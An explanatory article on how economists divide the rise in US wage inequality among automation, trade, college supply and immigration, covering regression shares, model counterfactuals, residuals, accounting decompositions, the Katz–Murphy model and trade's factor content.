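# How economists divide changes in wages among automation, trade and labor supply

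## What it means to explain a share of wage inequality

Wage inequality is the spread of pay among a country's workers. It has widened considerably in the United States since 1980, and economists have tried to divide the increase among its possible causes, including automation, imports, the supply of college graduates, and the weakening of unions and of the minimum wage. They usually report their answers as percentages. One economist credits automation with half of the increase, for example, while another finds that trade accounts for very little. But "explains 50 percent" has at least three meanings in this literature, so two economists can report different numbers for the same cause without disagreeing about any fact.

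### The wages to be explained

Economists often describe the spread of pay with three wages. A tenth of workers earn less than the 10th-percentile wage, half earn less than the median, and nine tenths earn less than the 90th-percentile wage. The 90/50 ratio, the 90th-percentile wage divided by the median, measures inequality in the upper half. The 50/10 ratio, the median divided by the 10th-percentile wage, measures it in the lower half. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, computes these wages from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. In 2025 the three wages were $14.56, $25.67 and $64.52 an hour, according to EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. The table gives EPI's figures for their growth after inflation and the ratios that follow from those figures.

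| Year | 10th percentile, change since 1979 | Median, change since 1979 | 90th percentile, change since 1979 | 90/50 | 50/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| 1987 | −16.2% | +1.4% | +8.2% | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| 2000 | −5.0% | +6.6% | +20.3% | 2.25 | 1.96 |
| 2019 | +11.8% | +21.9% | +52.8% | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| 2024 | +29.0% | +29.0% | +63.5% | 2.52 | 1.74 |
| 2025 | +28.6% | +30.0% | +64.1% | 2.51 | 1.76 |

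Wage inequality in the upper half of the distribution rose for forty years and has barely changed since 2019. In the lower half, the ratio of the median wage to the lowest wages rose sharply within eight years, because the lowest wages fell by a sixth while the median stayed flat. The ratio then declined slowly, and after the pandemic it dropped back to its 1979 level. A cause that worked steadily from 1980 onward would fit the rise in upper-half inequality but not these changes in the lower half.

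Wage inequality also changed differently among men and women. The 50-10 wage ratio among men rose from 2.01 in 1979 to 2.28 in 1986 and was back to 2.01 by 2000, according to EPI's *50-10 wage ratios, by gender, 1979–2016*. Among women it rose from 1.43 in 1979 to 1.90 in 1987 and was still 1.81 in 2000. The gap between men's and women's median wages narrowed. In 2024 dollars, the median man's hourly wage rose from $24.23 in 1979 to $26.90 in 2024, and the median woman's from $15.28 to $22.90, according to EPI's *Wages for select demographic groups, 1979, 2019, and 2024 (2024$)*.

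The recent narrowing at the bottom seems to be real. *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, by the economist Arindrajit Dube, found that most of it survived through November 2025, and that it looked stronger after adjusting for workers' age, education and sex. Low earners faced somewhat higher inflation. When Dube's *Inflation inequality meets wage compression* gave each tenth of the wage distribution its own inflation rate, the 2019–2024 narrowing between the 90th and 10th percentiles shrank from 8.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the narrowing has stopped and may have begun to reverse. The 10th-percentile wage fell 0.3 percent in 2025. *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, a 2026 Richmond Fed note by John O'Trakoun, used weekly earnings and found that the ratio of median to 10th-percentile earnings has risen since 2022, though it is still below pre-pandemic levels.

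Education divides workers more sharply than anything in the table. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, tracks the median weekly earnings of full-time workers aged 25 and over. Between 1979 and 2024, after inflation, they changed as follows:

| | No high school diploma | High school only | Some college | Bachelor's degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −23% | −17% | −9% | +19% |
| Women | +8% | +7% | +8% | +38% |

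Workers without a diploma were a much larger part of the workforce in 1979 than in 2024, when they were under 6 percent of the BLS total, so some of the men's 23 percent fall may reflect a change in who is in the group.

*Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) puts the college premium, the raw gap in weekly earnings between college and high-school graduates, at 47 percent in 1961 and 75 percent in 2023. Most of the growth came between about 1980 and 2000, and the gap has since moved between 67 and 80 percent. A paper by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), finds that the premium fell from 62.6 log points (87 percent) in 2022 to 57.5 (78 percent) in 2026. A log point is one hundredth of a natural logarithm, which is close to one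 percent for small changes but not for gaps this large. Bengali and colleagues found a slight rise after the pandemic, perhaps because they used annual earnings, which can move differently from hourly pay.

### The vocabulary

The wage structure is the pattern of average pay across groups of workers defined by education, age, sex and similar traits. Differences between those averages, such as the college premium, are called between-group inequality. Pay also differs among people of the same age, sex and schooling, which is called within-group inequality. Many of the best-known percentages for how much of wage inequality a factor explains cover only between-group inequality.

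A task is a piece of work that goes into a product, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice. A routine task follows explicit rules, so the machines and software of 1980 to 2016 could in principle take it over. *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, a 2025 lecture by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, charts employment in routine work from 1963 to 2022. Among workers without college degrees, routine manual jobs fell from 25 to 12 percent of men's employment, and routine office jobs fell from 55 to 35 percent of women's.

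When a machine takes over a task, money that went to wages goes to the machine's owner. This tends to lower the labor share, which is the part of an industry's or a country's value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) that goes to workers. In Restrepo's charts, the labor share fell markedly in manufacturing, retail and wholesale between 1980 and 2020. It fell less in the economy as a whole because activity shifted toward sectors that use a lot of labor.

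The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers replace one kind of worker, or a machine, with another when relative costs change. In its simplest form, the model that Bengali and colleagues build on is

log(college wage / high-school wage) = D − (1/σ) · log(college labor / high-school labor),

where σ is the elasticity and D stands for how much the available technology favors college workers. With σ at 2, ten log points more college labor, relative to high-school labor, lowers the premium by five log points. With σ at 5 it lowers the premium by only two, because employers happily put graduates in jobs that others used to do.

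Worker rents are pay above what a worker could earn in another available job. A welder who makes $30 an hour and could get $24 elsewhere has a rent of $6 an hour, and can lose it without becoming less skilled.

In a general equilibrium analysis, prices, wages and industry sizes all adjust to a shock. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, describes the adjustments that matter most for automation. Industries grow or shrink, and displaced workers compete for the tasks of other groups, whose wages then change too. Economists call the effects of this competition ripple effects.

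### Three meanings of "explains"

The first meaning comes from regression. Take a set of worker groups, let y be each group's wage change and x its exposure to some cause, and fit the line y = α + βx + ε, where ε is whatever the line misses. The share of the variation in y that x explains is

share = β · Cov(y, x) / Var(y).

In an invented example, the wages of four equally large groups change by +20, +10, −10 and −20 log points, and the groups lose 0, 10, 10 and 20 percent of their tasks to machines. The covariance of the two is −100 and the variance of the task losses, x, is 50, so β is −2. The variance of the wage changes, y, is 250, so the share explained is (−2 × −100)/250, or 80 percent.

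Adding 15 points to every group's wage change would leave the slope, the covariance and the variance unchanged, so the share would still be 80 percent. The share concerns differences among groups, and it would be the same whether automation had raised or lowered everyone's wages. The missing intercept is this common effect, which comparisons of more and less exposed groups cannot detect.

The second meaning requires a model. The economist writes down equations for how firms and workers behave, sets the parameters from data, and runs the model with and without the cause. The part of the change that disappears without the cause is the part it explains. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) use this method in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. In their model, the pace of new technology since the 1970s raises the college premium by 32 percent. A model can include the common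 effect and the ripple effects that a regression leaves out, but its results depend on all its assumptions about behavior.

The two meanings can give quite different numbers for the same cause. In Restrepo's lecture, automation accounts for 70 percent of wage trends across groups in a regression, but 48 percent of wage changes in the full model, where displaced workers pass about half of the loss on to others. In the same model, automation accounts for 80 percent of the rise in the college premium. A single percentage quoted from this work is therefore ambiguous without the method used and the wage change it describes.

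In the third meaning, the explained share is a residual. Economists can observe wages and numbers of workers in the equation for the college premium, but they can't observe D, so they infer it from the rest of the equation. Suppose the premium rose 20 log points while the relative supply of college labor rose 30. With σ at 2, supply alone would have pushed the premium down by 15, so D must have risen by 35. With σ at 3, D must have risen by 30. Economists commonly call this rise skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that raises the demand for educated workers relative to others, though the calculation uses no data on technology. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* reports that David Autor of MIT makes the same point about the literature, that this approach assumes technology advances and does not measure it directly.

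In *Beyond the Race Between Education and Technology*, the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz defends calling the residual "technology" with evidence from outside the equation. For example, individual plants hired proportionately more educated workers even while those workers were becoming relatively more expensive. That is good evidence that demand shifted, but it doesn't show how much of the shift was due to technology, because the residual also includes the effects of trade, weaker unions and anything else that moved relative pay, as well as any error in the value of σ.

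### Splits that add up without showing causes

A fourth kind of number is often taken for one of these three. It comes from pure accounting, and the basic version bears the name of the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. An average wage is a sum over groups of each group's employment share times its wage, so a change in the average splits exactly in two:

change in average = Σ (change in share × midpoint wage) + Σ (midpoint share × change in wage),

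where each midpoint is the average of the first and last years.

Suppose high-school workers earn $20 in both years, while college workers' pay rises from $30 to $36 and their share of the workforce grows from 25 to 45 percent. The average wage rises from $22.50 to $27.20, a gain of $4.70. The changing mix of workers contributes $2.60 of that, and higher pay for college workers contributes $2.10. In *Decomposing Wage Stagnation*, Yamada (2026) applied an extended version of this calculation to Japan between 1980 and 2024 and found that the shrinking employment share of prime-age men, the best-paid group, held the average down.

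The Oaxaca–Blinder split, from 1973, does the same with regression coefficients. It separates the pay gap between two groups or two years into a part due to different characteristics, such as schooling, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. Economists use it most often on the gap between men and women and conventionally call the first part "explained". Later methods extend the idea from averages to the whole distribution by reweighting the workers of one year to resemble those of another.

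This arithmetic does not identify causes. In the example above, computers may have raised college pay, and the higher pay may have drawn more people into college, in which case one cause produced both terms. Or the increase in graduates may have kept college pay from reaching $40, in which case the $2.60 overstates the effect of that increase on average pay.

Katz's main figures are this kind of accounting. Rising pay for post-secondary schooling makes up 54 percent of the increase in US wage inequality since 1980. The share was 75 percent for 1980 to 2000 and 33 percent for 2000 to 2023. These figures show which part of pay the increase came from, but they are compatible with almost any explanation of why schooling came to pay more. Azar and his co-authors multiply the wage penalty they estimate for AI-exposed occupations by the extra exposure of college graduates. The result equals 28 percent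 of the recent fall in the college wage premium, and they call it noncausal.

### The order of counting

Even a perfect causal model leaves each cause's share ambiguous when the effects overlap. For example, software and imports might each have raised the college premium by 12 points alone, but by only 20 points together. The effects could overlap because software had already eliminated some of the jobs that imports would have ended.

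If causes A and B would each add 12 points to wage inequality alone but add 20 together, A's share depends on the order in which they are counted. Counted first, A explains 12 of the 20 points, or 60 percent. Counted after B, it adds only 8, or 40 percent. Both figures are correct. When causes reinforce each other, a cause explains more if it is counted last. If each alone added 6 points and both together added 20, A would explain 30 percent counted first and 70 percent counted last.

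Many studies add causes one after another and report each increment, which implicitly assigns the whole interaction to whichever cause comes later. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, objects to this and proposes listing each cause's separate effect and the interaction, which are 12, 12 and −4 in this example. This is more transparent, but it no longer gives a single share for A.

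The Shapley average, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, gives a single share by taking the mean of A's contribution over every possible order, which here is (12 + 8)/2 = 10 points, or 50 percent. Kitagawa's midpoints do the same for a two-way split. Valuing the new graduates at the old wages attributes $2.00 of the $4.70 to the changing mix, valuing them at the new wages attributes $3.20, and the midpoint is $2.60.

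Averaging makes the shares add up and treats the causes alike, but it does not correct errors in the estimates of 12, 12 and 20. A's share can also change if someone divides B into two causes and averages again. Few people outside economics want to know this average. If a government undid A today and B stayed in place, the premium would fall by 8 points, not 10.

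## The supply of and demand for college graduates

The college premium rises when employers' demand for graduates grows faster than the number of graduates, and falls when demand grows more slowly. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out this idea in the 1970s, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz gave it its usual name in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*. Economists can count graduates but have to infer demand, and most of the arguments about the race are about how they infer it.

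### The Katz–Murphy model

Katz and Kevin Murphy applied the idea to US wages in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987* (1992). The model treats the economy as one large firm that employs college labor, H, and high-school labor, L. Its output is

Q = [α(aH)^ρ + (1 − α)(bL)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here a and b stand for the productivity of each kind of labor, α for the share of work activities that goes to college labor, and ρ for how easily one kind replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). The model assumes that firms pay each kind of worker what the last one hired adds to output, so it has no place for unions, minimum wages or worker rents. Dividing one wage by the other and taking logs gives

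ln(wH/wL) = (1/σ) · [D − ln(H/L)], where D = σ ln(α/(1 − α)) + (σ − 1) ln(a/b).

D is relative demand, measured in the same units as supply, so a ten-log-point rise in demand exactly offsets a ten-log-point rise in the supply of graduates. (If an equation puts D outside the bracket, that D is in units of wages and equals this one divided by σ.) Technology can raise D by giving college workers a larger share of activities (a higher α) or, if σ is above 1, by making them more productive relative to other workers.

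Suppose σ is 1.6 and relative demand for graduates grows 4 percent a year. If relative supply grows 3 percent a year, the premium grows by (4 − 3)/1.6, or about 0.6 log points a year. If supply growth slows to 2 percent, the premium grows by (4 − 2)/1.6, or 1.25 log points a year, twice as fast. Technology advances at the same speed in both cases, so someone who looked only at the premium could mistake the slowdown in supply for faster technological change.

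Katz and Murphy needed an assumption about D to estimate σ, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. They assumed that D grew along a straight line, so any departure of the premium from a straight line had to come from supply. In their data, ten extra log points of relative supply went with a premium about seven log points lower, so σ was about 1.4. The trend in D alone raised the premium by about 3.3 log points a year.

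### Two centuries of the race

*Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) traces US wage gaps from 1825 to 2017. National figures on pay by education do not exist for most of that period, so for the earlier years the paper compares clerks, who typically had a high-school education, with production workers. The figures for 1825 to 1875 cover civilians who worked for the US military. The gap between clerks and production workers widened from the 1820s to 1914, as large firms wanted more clerks than the few high schools could provide. High schools then spread, and the wage premium for finishing high school fell until 1960. The college premium fell from 1914 to 1950, recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, fell in the 1970s and rose steeply after 1980, and by 2017 it was above its 1914 level.

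Average schooling among Americans rose from 7.3 years for those born in 1876 to 13.2 years for those born in 1951, a gain of 0.79 years per decade. The gain slowed to 0.29 years per decade for people born between 1951 and 1987.

Autor and colleagues fitted the Katz–Murphy equation to data for 1914–2017 with smooth demand trends and estimated σ at 1.62. The equation fits well except in the 1940s, the late 1970s and the early 1980s. They attribute the first two exceptions mainly to union strength and wage-setting by government, which the model leaves out. The table compares the decades before and after 1979, in log points per decade. The demand figures are calculated from the other two rows and σ.

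| | 1939–1979 | 1979–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College premium | −2.2 | +7.2 | +9.4 |
| Relative supply of college labor | +31 | +21 | −10 |
| Implied relative demand | about +27 | about +33 | about +6 |

Growth in the college wage premium sped up by 9.4 points a decade. Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of this to slower supply growth and 38 percent to faster demand growth. Using later data, Katz attributes about three quarters to supply and one quarter to demand.

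These percentages divide the acceleration in the premium, not its total rise. After 1979 the supply of graduates still grew faster than that of other workers. With σ at 1.62, this growth alone would have lowered the premium by about 50 log points by 2017, so demand must have raised it by about 77 to produce the actual rise of 27. The 62 percent comes from comparing the actual rise with the rise of about 5 log points that would have occurred if college attendance had kept growing at its mid-century pace.

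The same economists also estimated how much of the rise in overall wage inequality came from higher pay for schooling. They calculated how much a year of education added to wages in 1980, 2000 and 2017. A year of college added 7.6 log points in 1980 and 14.1 in 2017, and a year of graduate school added 6.7 and 17.6. They then recalculated inequality among the workers of 1980 using the 2017 returns, and among the workers of 2017 using the 1980 returns, and averaged the two changes. Higher returns to education account for 57 percent of the increase in the variance of log wages from 1980 to 2017. The share was 75 percent for 1980–2000 and 38 percent for 2000–2017, close to the 33 percent in Katz's update.

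The variance grew by 0.058 after 2000, nearly as much as the 0.065 before. Most of the later growth came from widening gaps among college graduates, while inequality among workers without degrees hardly changed. A model that divides workers only into graduates and non-graduates cannot explain those gaps.

### Cohorts and immigrants

Supply also differs by age. In the 1980s the college premium rose much more for young men than for older ones, which is odd if all graduates compete in one market. David Card and Thomas Lemieux (2001), in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?*, argued that a 30-year-old graduate is an imperfect substitute for a 55-year-old one. College attendance had stopped growing among men born after about 1950, so young graduates became scarce first, and older ones only as those cohorts aged. Their equation adds a term for each age group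 j:

premium of group j = common terms − (1/σA) · [ln(Hj/Lj) − ln(H/L)],

where σA is the elasticity of substitution between age groups. If the relative supply of young graduates falls 20 log points behind the average and σA is 5, about what Card and Lemieux estimated, the young premium rises 4 points above what the common terms give.

Bengali and colleagues extended this to women, who were under 40 percent of college labor in the early 1960s and are now about half. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution among sixteen groups of graduates, divided by age and sex, is between about 8 and 13. Employers can therefore replace one kind of graduate with another fairly easily, which makes the effect of any one cohort smaller.

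The age pattern also has a demand-side explanation. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo propose in *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, that young graduates learn new technologies fastest, so a burst of invention raises their pay first. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (NBER, 2026) attributes half of the additional rise in the premium among the young to this mechanism. The age pattern therefore supports Card and Lemieux less firmly than it once did.

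Immigration adds workers with little schooling and workers with a lot of it, and economists have disagreed for two decades about how it affects the pay of native-born workers. In *The Labor Demand Curve Is Downward Sloping* (2003), George Borjas sorted US men by education and work experience and compared groups that received many immigrants with groups that received few. He found that a 10 percent increase in a group's size lowered its weekly pay by 3 to 4 percent. He estimated that immigration between 1980 and 2000 lowered the pay of the average native-born worker by about 3 percent, and of those without a high-school diploma by about 9 percent.

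Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri (2012), in *Rethinking the Effect of Immigration on Wages*, used a similar framework and got nearly the opposite result, mostly because of differences in two elasticities. They estimated that immigration between 1990 and 2006 raised average native pay by 0.6 percent in the long run and lowered the pay of earlier immigrants by 6.7 percent.

The elasticity of substitution between high-school graduates and dropouts measures how easily one group can replace the other. Suppose dropouts supply a fifth of all high-school labor and immigration increases their number by 20 percent. If dropouts are a separate kind of labor with an elasticity of 1.6, their relative wage falls by about 12 percent. If they are interchangeable with high-school graduates, high-school labor grows by only 4 percent, and its wage relative to college labor falls by about 2.5 percent. Ottaviano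 and Peri found the two groups to be close substitutes.

The other elasticity measures how easily immigrants replace natives with the same schooling and experience. Ottaviano and Peri estimated it at around 20, which is high but still low enough that much of the competition from new immigrants falls on earlier ones. Borjas, Jeffrey Grogger and Gordon Hanson replied that this result disappeared once they removed high-school students with jobs, whom Ottaviano and Peri had counted as dropouts.

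The dispute over immigration matters more for dropouts' wages than for the college premium. Immigrants include many college graduates as well as many people without high-school diplomas, so they change the ratio of college to high-school labor fairly little. Card's *Immigration and Inequality* (2009) attributed about 5 percent of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 to immigration.

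### What the demand trend contains

D is whatever value makes the equation fit, but Autor and colleagues give reasons to attribute its growth to technology. Case studies in banking and valve manufacturing found that new equipment raised the need for educated staff, and access to broadband and tax breaks for information technology shifted hiring toward graduates. Like Katz's evidence from individual plants, these studies don't show how much of the national trend came from technology. Autor and colleagues also accept that weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage could explain part of D's apparent acceleration after 1979.

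Jonathan Vogel, in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, found that raising the minimum wage has a small effect on the college premium at first, because it only affects workers at the minimum, and a much larger effect over time. According to Katz, adding the minimum wage to the model also reduces the slowdown in demand that the model otherwise implies for the years since the 1990s. Some of the apparent change in technology was therefore probably due to wage policy.

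Graduates rose from under 15 percent of workers in the 1960s to over 40 percent in 2022, and the groups with and without degrees now contain different kinds of people. In *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* (2025), Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues modeled schooling and training decisions from 1940 to 2020 and concluded that changes in how much effective labor workers supply explain the movements in the college premium better than changes in the price of skill do.

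The result also depends on σ. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2.5, but the Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) argues for 5. A σ of 1.5 implies that graduates became 48 times as efficient relative to other workers between 1963 and 2022, while a σ of 5 implies that they became twice as efficient. The results differ so much because efficiency enters D with a weight of σ − 1, which is 0.5 in the first case and 4 in the second. A 48-fold gain would fit actual economic growth only if the efficiency of workers without degrees had fallen by 85 percent, which the Cleveland Fed economists find hard to believe.

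An 85 percent fall in the measured efficiency of workers without degrees need not mean that they became less able, because the measure also includes α, the division of activities between the two groups. With σ at 1.5, the same fall would follow if these workers' share of activities shrank by a little under half while their ability stayed the same. Automation could shrink their share that much. The two-group model cannot separate lost tasks from lost ability, which is a large part of why economists later turned to models of tasks.

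σ is hard to estimate from time series because supply and demand both trend upward. Bengali and colleagues fitted data for 1961 to 2023 in several ways. They estimated σ at about 7 with a straight-line demand trend and about 2.4 with a trend that can curve.

### The flat premium after 2000

The standard supply-and-demand model fits the college wage premium well from 1961 to 1996. When Bengali and colleagues estimated it on those years and extended it forward, it predicted a premium for 2023 that was about 25 log points too high. Katz and his co-authors had already found that the model fits recent decades only if growth in demand for graduates slowed in the early 1990s, just as computers were spreading through offices.

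Critics think the slow growth of the college wage premium undermines the whole supply-and-demand approach. *Labor Day 2025 The Great Crash of the Economists* (2025), a reply to Katz from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), argues that a premium that has barely risen since 2000 contradicts the idea of steady skill-biased technological change. This is a fair objection to a constant trend in demand, but it has less force against the claim that supply and demand set the premium, since demand may grow faster in some decades than in others. However, if economists can choose the rate of demand growth after seeing the premium, the equation will fit any data, so they need independent evidence on demand.

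Bengali and colleagues let both the trend and σ change over time. They conclude that demand growth slowed from the mid-1980s and that by about 2010 demand was lowering the premium. Their estimate of σ rises from about 2.5 for 1961–1996 to about 6 for 1997–2023, which implies that employers now replace graduates with high-school graduates more readily. Online job ads give some independent support. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports that the number of ads requiring a degree for each ad without that requirement fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 by 2020.

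Their preferred version awkwardly implies that, by the end of the period, extra graduates raise the premium. They place little weight on this, and a simpler check, which re-estimates the effect over successive periods, doesn't reproduce it. It is still a sign that the data can barely support such a flexible model.

In *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium*, Valletta (2016) offered an older explanation, which pointed to the loss of middle-skill jobs and to weaker demand for advanced cognitive skills. When demand for those skills weakens, graduates move into jobs that people without degrees used to hold.

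Hassan and colleagues start by measuring the arrival of new technologies. In their model, graduates learn new technologies faster than others do, but this advantage fades as a technology becomes standard. The college wage premium therefore depends on how new the technologies in use are. A permanently faster pace of invention raises the premium only temporarily, because the new technologies eventually become standard too.

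To find technologies, they searched US patents for two-word phrases not in common use before 1930, such as "fiber optic", and matched them to Wikipedia's technology pages. They then looked for the phrases in 300 million job ads. NBER reports that 57 percent of jobs involving a brand-new technology need a degree, compared with 34 percent of jobs involving one that is 80 years old. About 25 to 30 technologies a year emerged before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. A technology is most widespread in the job market about 35 years after it appears, so the burst of the 1980s raised demand for graduates long after it ended. In the 2025 version, the premium takes until 2080 to fall halfway back to its old level.

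If the supply of graduates is held constant, that version produces a 27-point rise in the premium, close to the 28 points in the data. When Hassan and colleagues let supply grow as it did, that growth lowers the premium by 80 points, the pace of technology adds 25, and an unexplained shift in demand has to add another 80. Their mechanism therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total increase in demand. It explains the timing better, because it produces the flattening after 2010 from data on patents and job ads, without a change in trend chosen to fit wages.

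The college wage premium has fallen recently. The abstract by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín on Marginal Revolution describes the drop in relative demand for graduates since 2022 as the first sustained one in a series going back to 1914. Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons why his model has diverged from the data since the pandemic. *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*, from the San Francisco Fed, put the premium's peak in the mid-2010s and attributed the decline up to 2022 to faster wage growth for high-school graduates. As *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out, the premium had stopped rising well before generative AI arrived, so its path over time can't show how AI affected it.

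### When supply steers technology

The Cleveland Fed economists estimate that technology has favored neither college graduates nor less educated workers since 2000. If that continues while the share of graduates keeps growing, they project that the college wage premium will fall from 89 percent on their measure to 76 percent by 2042. The projection assumes that the supply of graduates does not affect demand for them, but Daron Acemoglu of MIT has argued since the 1990s that it does.

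Companies develop technology to sell it, so a larger supply of graduates makes tools for graduates more profitable to invent, because the tools have more potential buyers. But goods made by scarce workers sell at higher prices, which rewards inventions for those workers. The first effect is stronger when σ is above 1. Lumen Learning's *Technology and the Wage Gap* quotes Acemoglu's historical examples. Migrants from the countryside and Ireland filled English cities with unskilled workers, which made skill-replacing machines profitable. In the twentieth century, rapid growth in skilled labor led inventors to build technologies that complement skill.

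In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, the relative productivity of college labor, a/b, ends up proportional to (H/L)^(σ−1). With this substituted into the Katz–Murphy equation, the effect of relative supply on the premium is −1/σ at first and σ − 2 in the long run, so an increase in the share of graduates eventually raises the premium if σ is above 2. If σ is 1.6, a 10-log-point increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers the premium by about 6 points at first and by 4 eventually. If σ is 2.5, the same increase lowers the premium by 4 points at first but eventually raises it by 5.

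This could explain why the premium fell in the 1970s, when the baby boomers finished college, and then rose so much. It fits the slowdown in demand less well, since the number of graduates relative to other workers has kept growing, though more slowly than before 1980. The timing is also compatible with a wave of inventions unrelated to the number of graduates.

If Acemoglu is right, supply and demand separate much less cleanly than the 62 and 38 percent shares suggest. Part of the growth in demand after 1979 would be a delayed effect of the earlier boom in college attendance, and demand would have grown faster if attendance had kept growing at its mid-century pace. Supply's share would be smaller than 62 percent, and if σ is above 2, the slower growth in graduates might eventually have held the college wage premium down.

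## Computers and trade weighed against each other in national data

The supply-and-demand model uses a single demand trend for computers, imports and anything else that made employers want more graduates. Computers and imports are both plausible causes of its growth after 1980. Computers took over clerical and production tasks, and imports from poorer countries came largely from industries that employ many people with little schooling. To compare the two, economists need to measure each without using wage data.

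### The labor inside imports

One approach treats imported goods as if they were imported workers. A country that buys its shirts abroad needs fewer sewing-machine operators, and the operators it no longer needs compete for other jobs. The factor content of trade is the labor a country would have needed to make its imports, minus the labor that goes into its exports. Borjas, Freeman and Katz (1997), in *How Much Do Immigration and Trade Affect Labor Market Outcomes?*, added this net labor to the US labor supply and used the Katz–Murphy equation to work out the effect on relative wages.

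For each education group k, the labor embodied in net imports is

T(k) = Σ (group k's labor in industry i) × (imports − exports of i) / (shipments of i),

summed over manufacturing industries. Take an industry with 50,000 high-school dropouts, 10,000 college graduates and net imports equal to a fifth of its shipments. It adds 10,000 dropouts and 2,000 graduates to the country's effective labor supply. Trade changes the log relative supply of college labor by ln(1 + T(H)/H) − ln(1 + T(L)/L), and the premium moves the other way by 1/σ times that amount.

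Imports from developing countries grew from 2.3 percent of US GDP in 1980 to 4.1 percent in 1996. Borjas and colleagues calculated that between 1980 and 1995 this trade raised the relative supply of high-school labor by only about 1.4 log points. With an elasticity of substitution between college and high-school labor of 1.41, that added one log point to the college premium of native-born workers, or about 5 percent of its 19.1-point rise. Trade accounts for about 8 percent of the fall in dropouts' relative pay, while immigration after 1979 accounts for 44 percent.

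Estimates of how much unskilled labor imports replace depend on who would have made the goods at home. The economist Adrian Wood objected that imports first close the plants with the least skilled workers, so the average workforce of the surviving plants understates the unskilled labor that imports replace. In a typical US manufacturing industry in 1990, dropouts were 17 percent of all workers but 40 percent of workers in the quarter of plants whose workers had the least schooling. Borjas and colleagues were sympathetic to Wood's objection and noted that the right figure for the unskilled labor embodied in imports could easily be three times the usual one.

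Their 5 percent already includes a partial correction, because it assumes that American producers would have replaced the imports using methods from ten to fifteen years earlier. On that assumption, ending all trade with developing countries in 1995 would have raised dropouts' relative wage by 1.2 log points. If producers had used 1970 methods and consumers had bought as much as before, the gain would have been 3.3 log points. Borjas and colleagues call these last two assumptions extreme. *Immigrants and Natives in General Equilibrium Trade Models*, a factor-content study that also allows for the less skilled workforce behind imports, concludes that changes in US trade almost certainly lowered wages at the very bottom.

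### When prices move and volumes do not

Trade can also lower wages when almost nothing crosses the border. Borjas and colleagues imagine a foreign firm that offers souvenirs of the Empire State Building at a lower price than American makers charge. The souvenir stands insist that the American makers match the price, the makers cut pay to do so, and no souvenirs are imported. A factor-content calculation would show no effect on wages.

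Trade theory has an account of how prices reach wages. Competition keeps each industry's price equal to its costs, so a change in the price must equal the changes in wages, weighted by their shares of cost. Suppose unskilled labor makes up 80 percent of costs in clothing and 30 percent in machinery, and skilled labor makes up the rest. If foreign competition lowers the price of clothing by 5 percent while the price of machinery stays put, then

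0.8w + 0.2q = −5 and 0.3w + 0.7q = 0,

where w and q are the percentage changes in unskilled and skilled wages. The solution is w = −7 and q = +3. A 5 percent fall in one price has opened a gap of 10 points between the two wages, and the volume of imports appears nowhere in the calculation. Economists call this result the Stolper–Samuelson theorem.

If trade had lowered the wages of unskilled workers in the 1980s, the prices of goods that use a lot of unskilled labor should have fallen relative to others. Robert Lawrence and Matthew Slaughter reported in 1993 that they had not, and that prices had risen slightly faster in industries with many production workers. When unskilled labor gets cheaper, each industry should also use more of it for every skilled worker, but Borjas and colleagues point out that the proportion of skilled workers rose within industries.

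Trade economists still disagreed about whether factor content measures anything useful, and some thought trade flows were irrelevant. Its defenders replied that it measures the pressure on wages when a country moves from no trade to a modest amount of it. Paul Krugman (2000), in *Technology, Trade, and Factor Prices*, argued that the critics were confusing the models with the thought experiments economists use to teach them. In the classroom exercise, students take a change in world prices as given and work out its effect on a small country. Finding trade's share of the rise in inequality requires estimating how US wages would have differed if trade had not grown, and the US economy is so large that the answer depends on the volume of trade.

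Factor content estimates also omit worker rents, the pay workers receive above what they could earn elsewhere. George Borjas and Valerie Ramey argued in 1995 that imports hurt less educated workers most in industries with a few dominant firms, because those firms share some of their profits with their workers. Imports can reduce those profits, and therefore pay, even where few workers lose their jobs.

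Imports from very low-wage countries surged after these studies. In *Trade and Wages, Reconsidered* (2008), Krugman asked whether trade's effect on wages was still modest. Most of the increase was in goods that looked skill-intensive, so the usual calculation implied little additional effect. But the industry classifications may be misleading. In a passage from the draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Paul Krugman on trade and wages* (2008), he noted that computers and electronics rank as the most skill-intensive US industry, yet developing countries, especially China, supply more than three quarters of its imports. If Chinese workers mainly assemble the machines, a calculation based on the American workforce counts them as engineers. Krugman concluded that economists could no longer safely call trade's effect on the income distribution minor.

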